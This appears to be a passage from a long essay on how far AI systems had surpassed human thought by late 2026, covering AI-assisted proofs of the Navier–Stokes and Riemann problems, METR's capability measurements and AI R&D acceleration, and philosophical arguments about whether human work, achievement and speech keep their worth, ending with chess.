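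The engineer's kind of knowledge is often enough to act on. Suppose a government thinks the chance of a superintelligence causing a disaster is somewhere between 5% and 50%, and can't narrow it down. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that it can be rational to leave such a belief indeterminate instead of settling on a single number. Suppose also that the government would lose 100 units in the disaster, and could halve its probability by spending 1 unit on a precaution. At 5%, the precaution saves 2.5 units on average, and at 50% it saves 25. It is worth taking at every probability in the range, so the government doesn't need to know which is correct. The answer would become unclear only if the chance might be below 2%.

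The calculation is much less helpful if nobody can tell whether the precaution would halve the danger or double it. Vinge's warning about avalanches, that the right nudge may not be obvious, applies here. But a traveller who doesn't know where she is going can still pack money, water and a phone charger, because they are useful in most places. This is an example of instrumental convergence, in which the same means serve many different goals. For a society, the equivalent might be keeping the ability to stop a machine, or to change course after learning more.

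People could also try to learn or decide what a machine's goals will be before it becomes too capable to correct. Forecasts about a greater mind depend most on knowing its goals, so success would make the future both safer and easier to predict. As in Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport, people wouldn't need to know each step the machine will take, but they should make sure it has the goal they intend.

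## How far machines have surpassed human thought by late 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven mathematical problems. Over the next twenty-six years, people solved one of them. Between September and November 2026, AI systems solved two more, with varying amounts of human help. Machines have gone furthest beyond human achievement in mathematics. The evidence is much more mixed for work that is harder to evaluate.

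### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The first of the two problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. For about ninety years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to speed up without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity, in much the same sense that 1/x has one at zero.

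OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. In the proof, the fluid begins at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it narrows, while its total energy stays finite. The difficulty was doing this with a smooth force, since an infinite one would make it easy. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity grow enormous, and they have to cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

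OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. They ran many copies of it as agents that could run code and message one another. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. After about fifty hours, nearly a hundred agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems, showed them this result, and used another AI system to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents and needed about 88 hours. A second model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math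 solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) fairly describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models, but the people acted more like heads of department than co-authors. They chose the problem, divided it into cases and noticed which lead was promising. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a person supplying any mathematical ideas during the work.

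Human ideas are easier to find in a related result released at the same time. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to show that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tao (2026) explained that they had extended Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach. That approach keeps adding small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the larger motion amplify them.

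### Hundreds of results, mostly from single prompts

A month later OpenAI released 722 papers by its internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups of results and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each group. That rate is low, but nobody had solved these problems before. Some were famous, though others may have stayed open mainly because few people had tried them.

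This release tells us more about cost than the Navier–Stokes proof does. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by the most expensive version of ChatGPT. A graduate student could afford that much computing, while very few universities could pay for 10,000 agents.

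### The Riemann hypothesis

The second prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

√x · ln x / 8π.

For example, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that this is within about 1.1 million of the true number.

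Anthropic reported that its model Claude attempted the problem in August 2026 and failed, but found a related result. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis.

Alpöge says the strategy was his. He started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts m times, there can be at most d/m solutions. But with whole numbers, there is no obvious way to make a zero count more than once. Alpöge had a toy problem in which something like Stepanov's argument worked, and he steered Claude to the real situation that resembled it.

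They then thought of imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using a chain of about √X links to study the primes up to X, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Much of the remaining work was in a field he says he has little mastery of, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

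This was a real collaboration, and Alpöge's role was more mathematical than that of OpenAI's researchers in September. Claude's failure in August is some evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered, though the model may also have improved by November.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. Two other programs had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand.

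So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why. Even Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around his own proof. Mathematicians have since begun to understand it better. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, reports that a version of the proof about 150 times shorter appeared after five days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, provides a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. The guide still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

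This is an early test of Vinge's comparison between people and dogs. No one has ever simplified a mortgage enough for a dog to understand it. The first weeks of work on this proof fit Vinge's view less well than Twirlip's reply that people could follow a greater mind given enough time. But Claude is presumably far from the kind of mind Vinge meant.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that are hard to mark

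METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives models the same tasks. Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR calls the length at which a model succeeds half the time its time horizon. That length is measured in hours of human work, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task far sooner than a person would. It also fails at about half of such tasks.

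In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

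The trend is more reliable than any single figure in it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses a model whose horizon METR had estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test contained few very long tasks and METR had often had to guess how long people would need for them. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had put her middle estimate for the end of 2026 at 24 hours, but by early March she thought that was much too low.

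Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can mark the answer and hard when nobody will know for years whether a research direction was good. Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a program such as Lean can check a proof of any length.

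Two tasks are limited evidence of a general weakness, and Kinniment and her colleagues found that models are also improving at work that is hard to score. But in the same season that models produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they also produced many test designs that METR couldn't use. The proof alone therefore doesn't show that machines now think better than people about everything.

### Whether proof is the creative part

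In July 2026, before any of these proofs, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, ended his lecture by predicting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. In October, Klainerman (2026) replied in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that such predictions were irresponsible and would demoralize young mathematicians. The predictions may well be demoralizing, but that doesn't make them false. His better argument is that the main purpose of mathematics isn't to prove theorems.

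Klainerman's example is the old question of whether a formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of a given degree. The school formula solves every quadratic equation, and longer formulas solve every equation of the third or fourth degree. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula works for all equations of the fifth degree, but his proof did not make it very clear what was special about five.

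Évariste Galois explained it a few years later. He considered the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that preserve the algebraic relations among them. These rearrangements form what mathematicians now call a group. Galois showed that an equation can be solved with arithmetic and roots exactly when its group can be broken down, step by step, into pieces in which the order of rearrangements makes no difference. The general equation of the fifth degree has a group of 120 rearrangements, and 60 of those form a block that cannot be broken down in this way. The equation x⁵ = 2 also has degree five, but its group has only 20 rearrangements and can be broken down, so the equation can be solved with roots. Klainerman observes that hardly anyone reads Abel's proof now, while Galois's ideas are fundamental throughout mathematics.

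He adds that a famous conjecture might be settled by a new concept, a powerful extension of known methods, or a calculation too long for people, and that each would be a different kind of evidence about the future. The Riemann proof, which came a month later, is hard to classify. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on a very early look the proof seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in two large areas of mathematics, which suggests an extension of known methods. Alpöge's description of the theta lifts sounds more like a new idea, one that came partly from Claude.

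Klainerman's distinction between proving and understanding still holds after the November proof, whose seventeen million lines, which nobody has absorbed, illustrate it better than Abel does. In October he also called the prospect of leaving theorem proving entirely to AI "still far from today's reality". The proof doesn't refute this, since Alpöge chose the strategy, but it makes "far" harder to defend.

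The distinction also doesn't show that machines can't invent concepts. Klainerman argues that they can't because models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking behind them. But published proofs also leave out the failed attempts, and models have still learned to find new proofs, partly because developers also train them on the models' own attempts, as he acknowledges in a note. He also asks what quantity a machine could optimize to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. Nobody knows, but evolution selected only for leaving descendants, and it still produced people who invent concepts, such as Galois.

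His view of what has happened so far is better supported. No result from 2026 has yet given mathematicians a concept they use the way they use groups. That is weak evidence after only a few weeks, since Galois died in 1832 and his work reached most mathematicians only when a journal printed it in 1846. After four months, Tsimerman's prediction about proofs looks very good, but his predictions about conjectures and definitions have not yet come true.

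Klainerman also objected that the September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem relied on a specially designed outside force, and so taught people little about real fluids. Tao reports that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with a great deal of help from AI, proved that a fluid can break down without any outside force. This answers the objection about the force, but Klainerman also wants to know whether such breakdowns are so rare that almost every fluid would flow smoothly for ever. He thinks this question is still far beyond both people and AI. He may be right that it is the better question, but the machines answered the one the Clay Institute chose in 2000.

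### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks it is a mistake to call AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she recalls challenging the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She asked how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He asked in return whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

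Bengio's reply concerns what a machine could do in principle, whereas Vallor was asking what people do that the definition omits. Her example is playing with your child, which has no solution and which nobody does better by finishing sooner. OpenAI's charter is narrower still, defining artificial general intelligence as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Vallor points out that we don't call cheetahs or aeroplanes superhuman just because they are faster than we are, and says Superman deserves the word because he also loves, grieves and doubts.

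METR's measure illustrates her point. Measuring a task's length requires someone to say when it is finished. A skilled programmer fixes a bug in forty minutes, and a model can then attempt the same fix, but there is no corresponding figure for how long a skilled father takes to play with his daughter. A time horizon of 27 hours, or even 27 years, would therefore provide no information about such activities.

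Vallor's objection is a good reason not to infer the value claim from the contribution claim. A machine can do more tasks better than people without gaining more of what people value in one another. But the objection does little to weaken the other claims. A cheetah can outrun a person even though nobody calls it superhuman, and Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require machines that love or grieve. Vallor also says that present systems have no inner life at all, but that claim is more disputed, and her point about definitions doesn't depend on it.

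### Whether AI can improve itself without people

On this evidence, machines are now better than people at finding proofs for at least some very hard problems and at many well-defined programming tasks. This is mostly what Vinge called weak superhumanity, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours can try more ideas than any group of people could in that time. Nobody has shown that machines are better than people at choosing research questions or inventing concepts, and no result so far requires reasoning that people could never follow.

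Good's explosion would also need machines that go on designing better machines without human help. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the company let outsiders examine its research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

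A doubling is large, but it doesn't show that the process could run without people. Suppose a research project used to take people ten months, with five spent writing code and running experiments and five spent deciding what to try. If AI reduced the first five months to nothing, research would go twice as fast, but people would still be just as necessary for deciding what to try. Any further speedup would require AI to take over some of those decisions, and METR's November tests found that models did badly at work close to this. Still, a researcher who expects people to keep making those decisions would need a reason, and METR's failure to find a bottleneck is some evidence against that expectation.

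Klainerman compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have built many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. He thinks AI is in the same position, with systems that improve pieces of their own software while people set the goals and judge the results. He is right about present systems, but the comparison is too pessimistic. Biologists have no working process to start from, whereas AI companies already have one that turns each generation of models into the next. That process includes people, whose work the companies are trying to automate one job at a time.

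It is difficult for outsiders to judge how far machines have advanced. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret it. Mowshowitz reads the findings as a sign that self-sustaining improvement may be less than a year away if present trends continue. This is an extrapolation, and no one has yet demonstrated such improvement.

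## Whether human work and speech lose their worth when machines do better

Even if machines go on to surpass people at everything, including choosing research questions and inventing concepts, that alone wouldn't make everything humans say or make worthless, contrary to the contribution claim. A village doctor's patients need her even though there are better doctors in the capital, because those doctors can't see everyone. She becomes unnecessary only if a better doctor is always free. Software could come close to that, since its owners can run as many copies as they have computers for. Even then, patients who wanted something from her besides a cure would still need her.

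### Being first and being needed

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman writes that about once a week since ChatGPT's release, he has felt fits of dread at the thought that everyone may lose their job. He leaves open when that might happen and asks whether human life would then suffer a loss that nothing could make up for.

He starts with discovery, which he was brought up to prize. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to arrive "without the reward of priority". Only one expedition can be first, and if machines make all the remaining discoveries, no human can devote a life to making them.

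Lederman decides that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life was worse for it, because he saved just as many people. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter because they bring joy to the discoverer, produce understanding, or solve somebody's problem.

The example works only because the alien kept quiet. If it had published its results in 1900, Fleming's discovery in 1928 would have saved nobody, and a superintelligence working for people would presumably publish. So the example should comfort a scientist who wants to be first, but not one who wants to be useful. It also suggests that working through a proof a machine has already found can still be worthwhile for a student, since she can understand it as well as if nobody had found it before. Lederman agrees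 that some truths are good to understand no matter who discovers them first.

He then turns to usefulness, or "service", which he defines as work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks service is clearly good in itself and that losing it would be a real loss, but that other things could compensate for it. He argues that most work is bad and that many people would be glad to stop. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about quitting his job, cycling to Tibet and spending his time reading philosophy. The post became popular among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also thinks it would be extremely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

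That second argument is hard to answer. A nurse who wished for a full ward so she could feel needed would have forgotten what nursing is for. But she can be glad the ward is empty and still miss the work, and Lederman thinks she would have reason to miss it.

Looking after one's own children is a harder case. Lederman reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that parents who loved their children might leave even this to robots, which would never lose patience. Lederman is unsure, but thinks that with small, everyday needs, the value of people helping one another might outweigh their doing it worse than robots. That seems right for a bedtime story, because a child who asks for her father wants him to read it even if a robot would read it better. The argument is less convincing if her father often frightens her.

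### A loss worth grieving

Lederman looks for a past loss like the one he fears. In 1873 the mathematician William Shanks published π to 707 digits, nearly 200 of them wrong. He also spent years compiling a table of reciprocals that a machine could have made in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. When machines overtake people at a task, further human work on it is no longer useful, but this doesn't change how useful earlier work was to people at the time, such as those who consulted Shanks's table.

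He finds a closer parallel in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Neighbouring villages have different words for the same chestnut porridge, and every hundred yards of the walk to one village's summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up, too fast to name the places they pass, and they no longer speak the dialect. Grieving the dialect's loss is reasonable, but even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

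Lederman concludes that a world that doesn't need human work could be much better than ours overall, with love, friendship, wonderful art, projects that people choose for themselves, and the lifelong work of shaping one's own character. He still feels fear and grief, because he was brought up to be proud of a different kind of life. He assumes that the machines meet everyone's needs. When a reader objected that people might have to worry about food and shelter, he agreed that these practical questions mattered more.

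Another part of his dread, which doesn't come from his upbringing, is that he expects the machines' projects to be too alien for him to feel part of them. At present he understands enough of other people's science and art to feel part of a joint effort, though he calls his own work a backwater. Gervet, in *Does meaning require authorship*, worries similarly that people may become the audience of history instead of its authors. He lists a scientist who wants to make a discovery and a teacher who wants to shape the next generation among the people with something to lose. Only the scientist is an author of history in any grand sense. Most people have never been one, and a teacher can find her life meaningful because of thirty children. She would struggle to find that meaning if the children no longer needed her, which could happen whether or not she understood the machines' science.

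### Hofstadter's fear

Lederman says he feels closest to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who fears that machines will make human depth look shallow. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter mocked the idea that a mass-produced music box might soon turn out pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written, calling it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" (reprinted in arj.no's *Douglas Hofstadter is discussing music and artificial intelligence*, 2006).

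In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, a program the composer David Cope had written. He had revered Chopin all his life and was certain nobody could fool him, so he went straight to his piano to play it. In the essay *Sounds Like Bach*, he wrote that he had been struggling with the matter for several years and still had "no clear resolution". By 2014 he was telling engineers at Google that he was terrified.

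Language models made Douglas Hofstadter's worry about machines worse. In an interview posted in June 2023 and transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that they made him feel "diminished", and that perhaps the human mind was less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. He expected machines to become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". He said it almost felt as if people would soon be eclipsed, "and rightly so, because we're so imperfect and so fallible".

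Hofstadter fears that machines will surpass us as far as we surpass cockroaches. His other fear doesn't require superintelligence. If a fairly simple program like David Cope's EMI can write a convincing mazurka, he fears, then writing mazurkas never took much depth. But EMI worked by taking apart a composer's pieces and recombining what it found, so it needed Chopin's music to imitate a style that Chopin had to develop himself.

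This reply works less well for the proofs of 2026, which nobody had written before, so they need a different answer. Hofstadter has always thought that the brain's hardware produces the mind, so he can't object to a mechanism as such, only to one simpler than he had hoped. A simpler mechanism may disappoint someone who admired Chopin for having an unfathomable brain, but it gives someone who loves a mazurka because it sounds homesick no reason to love it less.

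By June 2026 Hofstadter was defending human effort on other grounds. In *Why learning a language still matters* (Hofstadter, 2026), he accepts that AI can help anyone to read and write in almost any language. But he thinks we lose "honest engagement with the magic organ that makes us human" in exchange, and that a language is worth learning because it is hard. If he is right, part of the worth of learning a language lies in the effort, which a machine can't make for the learner.

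### Achievement when a machine could do it

John Danaher, an Irish lawyer and philosopher, set aside income in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work* (2016) and asked what people would do with their lives. He thinks that paid work is mostly bad for people and that they can find excellence, company and status elsewhere. But he also fears that AI could "sever" them from larger goods by discovering truths and relieving suffering before they can. People would then be left with enjoying beauty and playing games, perhaps in virtual worlds. Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* even finds something to learn from the *hikikomori*, Japanese recluses, though he acknowledges that many people regard their condition as a serious mental health problem.

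Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, look more closely at what people could lose at work, even if they keep their jobs. They judge an achievement by four things:

1. The value of the result. Curing a disease is a greater achievement than stapling papers together.
2. The person's part in bringing it about. A lottery winner hasn't achieved her wealth, because luck did nearly all of it.
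3. What it cost her in effort, time and attention, including years of practice.
4. Whether she did it voluntarily.

They argue that automation tends to weaken the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm uses less of his own judgement. People who maintain the machines are like a musician's road crew, who are necessary to the concert but don't perform in it. Supervisors lose less, but even the designers of AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, didn't think of its winning moves.

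By this standard, Alpöge achieved a lot when he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, since the strategy was his. OpenAI's researchers contributed less of the mathematics in the Navier–Stokes proof. Someone who typed a single prompt and received a new theorem achieved very little, however good the theorem was.

None of the four conditions depends on what somebody else could have done. A woman who walks up a mountain has achieved something even if a cable car runs to the top. Danaher and Nyholm add that the effort mustn't be arbitrary, because people can't earn more praise just by making a task harder. But Lederman follows the philosopher Bernard Suits in thinking that people could find purpose in "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which might include her walk even if the cable car seems to make it arbitrary.

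Whether a cable car makes climbing a mountain pointless depends on what the climber wants. If she wants to climb, the steepness is part of what she came for. If she is carrying medicine to someone at the top, she should take the cable car. Achievement can therefore keep its worth when machines do better, as long as people value the activity itself, but that doesn't help people who want to achieve things that others need.

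Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that Danaher and Nyholm don't make clear whether they mean that some achievements will disappear or that people will have fewer opportunities for achievement overall. The second would follow only if automation removed more opportunities than it created. The objection is fair for the next few years, when a chemist freed from routine measurements might attempt something more ambitious. It is weak in the world the contribution claim describes, where a machine would also do the more ambitious work better.

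In that world, people would also lose the point of trying. Scripter reports that the philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther call this a "striving gap": nobody can sensibly set out to achieve a result that machines will bring about anyway. In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, they reject Danaher's virtual games as a substitute and recommend various kinds of social work and more passive ways of being in touch with meaningful things, perhaps including listening to music. By 2025 Rüther had extended the idea to other "meaningfulness gaps", arguing that automating a task can remove more than the chance to achieve something.

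Scripter answers Danaher more directly, arguing that some activities transform the person who does them and that this sets a hard limit on what AI can take away. People don't become patient by having a machine do the tasks that require patience. The limit may be less strict than Scripter thinks, because a superintelligence might offer an implant that made people patient or fluent in Italian overnight. But the implant couldn't give a man the experience of having learned Italian from his grandmother over ten summers, so it would be no substitute if he values that experience as well as the fluency.

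Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living*, challenges the reply that people without jobs can find meaning in families, sport or hobbies. He argues that a life's meaning builds up over time. A court interpreter who has spent thirty years learning her trade can't simply replace it with pottery, even if pottery is just as worthwhile. Her loss is worse while other people still have jobs, because a society that honours paid work will treat her as a failure.

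This gives Lederman's grief a firmer basis but also limits its scope, since Scripter is writing about the transition and accepts that work need not be central to a meaningful life. Children who grew up without paid work, for example, wouldn't have spent thirty years becoming interpreters.

### Vocations, hobbies and Mr Darcy

Conti doubts that even those children would be all right. In *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, another essay for Compact, he argues that people have always wanted "not just poetry, but poets", because practising an art or a science produces a kind of person worth admiring. He expects a future with more science and few or no scientists. He describes giving Claude some primary sources for an article he was planning and prodding it a little in the right direction. Within minutes it reached conclusions close to the ones he had meant to argue for, which he found "phenomenally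 deflating".

In his main argument, about vocations, Conti borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's idea that some states of mind come only as by-products of aiming at something else. A surgeon gets a sense of purpose from his work because he believes that he is healing people. If he operated only to feel purposeful and didn't care whether his patients recovered, he wouldn't get that feeling. Once anyone can get the same result or better by pressing a key, Conti argues, nobody will be able to believe that their work matters. People would then have only hobbies, which he thinks aren't enough.

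The point about by-products is true, but it applies to hobbies too. A chess player who only wants to feel absorbed, and doesn't care whether she wins, won't be absorbed for long. Vocations differ from hobbies because somebody else benefits. Lederman also expects to lose this service to others, and Conti is right that surgeons would lose it. Whether everyone would lose it depends on whether people need anything that only another person can give them.

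Jon Barlow, in *Everyone a Darcy*, finds an inconsistency in Conti's argument. Conti says that philosophy requires a love of wisdom, which no chatbot can have, yet concludes that philosophy will "simply die". Barlow replies that philosophy's need for human love is a reason for it to survive. People already learn by working through solved problems, and the violin has been "solved" without discouraging anyone from becoming a virtuoso. Conti could answer that fewer people will make the effort when nobody needs the result, but this prediction about motives doesn't show that the effort would be worthless.

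Barlow's other example is Mr Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, who has no profession. He looks after his estate and the people who depend on it, upholds justice as a magistrate, and courts Elizabeth Bennet. Barlow thinks it would be wrong to call any of this a hobby. But most of it is a vocation in exactly Conti's sense. A superhuman steward would repair the tenants' roofs sooner, and a superhuman magistrate might judge them more fairly. The courtship is different, because Elizabeth cares who proposes to her, not just how well the proposal is worded.

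Barlow's smaller example is more convincing. He will spend five minutes watching schoolchildren compete to draw a perfect circle by hand in chalk, even though he knows an instrument can draw one. He objects to putting people and machines on a single scale. A spectator can easily follow that advice, but a patient choosing between a human surgeon and a machine has to compare how well they operate.

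### Having something to say

Conti also expects conversation to suffer, predicting in a post that people with endless leisure "will have little of note to say to one another". Borretti quotes the post to support one of his three reasons for doubting that people would simply enjoy one another's company after a singularity.

Borretti expects people to stop meeting, because work, universities and even cities will lose their purpose. He made many of his friends by writing free software with other programmers, and says he is living off a "pre-AI supply of friends" that younger people don't have. His argument is convincing about groups that form to exchange help, but other groups form to do something together and still need people. A choir that is short of tenors, for example, can't use a recording of a better tenor instead.

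He admits that the competition from artificial entertainment has less to do with AI than with consumer technology in general, since many people already come home from work and watch TikTok. He may well be right that people will spend less time in company. But people often choose the easier thing without thinking it better, as when they eat crisps instead of cooking dinner for friends, so his argument doesn't show that company would be worth less.

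Perhaps struggle does make people interesting, as Conti thinks, but a life without work needn't make them dull company, because they could still struggle with a stammer, a difficult brother or the violin. Friends don't say much of note to one another now, either. A woman who has been up all night with a baby already knows she looks tired, but when a friend says so, she may still be glad that somebody noticed.

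Borretti adds that if people live for a very long time, their old friends will gradually drift away or die, and they won't be able to make new ones. That would follow only if people had stopped meeting. If choirs and similar groups survive, people can go on making friends.

### What a machine could take from a eulogy

A remark can be worth making because it informs the hearer, is original, expresses the speaker, or binds speaker and hearer, as a promise or an apology does. Suppose a woman has to speak at her father's funeral. A machine that has read his letters and forty years of family emails could write a better speech than hers.

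The machine could tell the mourners more about him than his daughter could. It has the dates and the route numbers, and it may have found out that he once spent his day off driving a lost child home. She knows things that aren't in any letter, such as the tune he hummed while parking, but once she has told the machine, it can use them too. A superior machine would remove most of the first reason, but not all of it, because people would still be the original source on some subjects. Even a perfect machine doctor would have to ask a patient where it hurts, unless it could read the answer from the patient's brain. Similarly, only the daughter can tell the mourners whether she has forgiven her father.

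It could also describe his kindness more freshly than she could. The contribution claim may be completely right about originality. But originality matters far less at a funeral, where nobody minds familiar praise, than it does to mathematicians, whose papers are valuable mainly for telling others something new.

A better speech expresses her grief better only if she means it. She can make the machine's words her own, as people do with a hymn or the verse in a card. But when she had to write the speech herself, the mourners could tell that she had sat up working on it and that the clumsy joke was hers. If a machine might have written it, they can no longer tell this from good wording. Lederman has a similar worry. Handwriting was once part of a person's style, and he wonders whether people will lose their voices too when machines help with everything they write. Machines can thus make expression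 harder to recognize, even though they cannot do it for anyone. She might respond by speaking without notes. Experiments can test how much audiences care, but the Peruvians in Cowen's example, who wanted a person to come and listen to them, would understand why she made the effort.

At the end of the speech, she promises her mother a home and apologizes to her brother for a long quarrel. The promise binds her even if the machine drafted it, just as a contract binds the person who signs it and not the lawyer who wrote it. The machine could promise to look after her mother itself, and might be more reliable, but her mother would still not have her daughter's promise. The apology is more delicate because it also has to express regret. If her brother learns that a machine wrote it, he may feel that she hasn't apologized.

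The fourth reason therefore still holds when a machine can find better wording, but a loss of power could remove it, because she can offer her mother a room only if she still decides who lives in her house.

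## What happened in chess, Go, writing and mathematics after machines pulled ahead

Chess and Go players have lived with stronger machines for a long time, and writers and mathematicians have recently begun to. Their experience is a partial test of whether people stop caring about human work once a machine can surpass it. Mourners would want to hear the daughter's speech because they know her, but a chess fan in Brazil may follow a world champion he has never met. Human chess has kept its public even though fans can watch two programs play better than any person at any hour, which suggests that people care about more than how good a performance is.

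### Chess

Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997. In 2006 a program on an ordinary computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, and people have had no realistic chance against the best programs since. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that Chess.com had 35 million accounts in June 2020 and has more than 277 million now. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day.

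Both counts were made long after computers became unbeatable, so they can't show whether losing to machines drove anyone away at first. Some of those accounts must also be inactive. Averre credits the growth to the pandemic, smartphones and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, none of which has much to do with chess programs. Still, many people have taken up chess on phones that can run programs stronger than any human player, and this doesn't seem to have discouraged them.

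The evidence about money is mixed. According to ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026), chess professionals once barely earned enough to live on, and most of the top players are now millionaires. But the 1990 world title match between Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov offered about $3 million, and the 2024 match offered $2.5 million, worth well under half as much after inflation. Prizes depend on sponsors and quarrels among organizers as well as public interest. Averre thinks few games are so popular and make so little money.

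In November 2026 Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov met in Geneva to play for the world chess title. ChessBase's *World Chess Championship* (2026), a review of the press coverage, lists the relevance of human chess in the age of AI among the subjects journalists covered. The official broadcast used AI to predict moves and estimate each player's chances of winning (ChessBase, *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match*, 2026). Timur Turlov, the new president of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), told Averre that he also wants to show viewers the drama in a grandmaster's mind, perhaps by tracking where the player looks.

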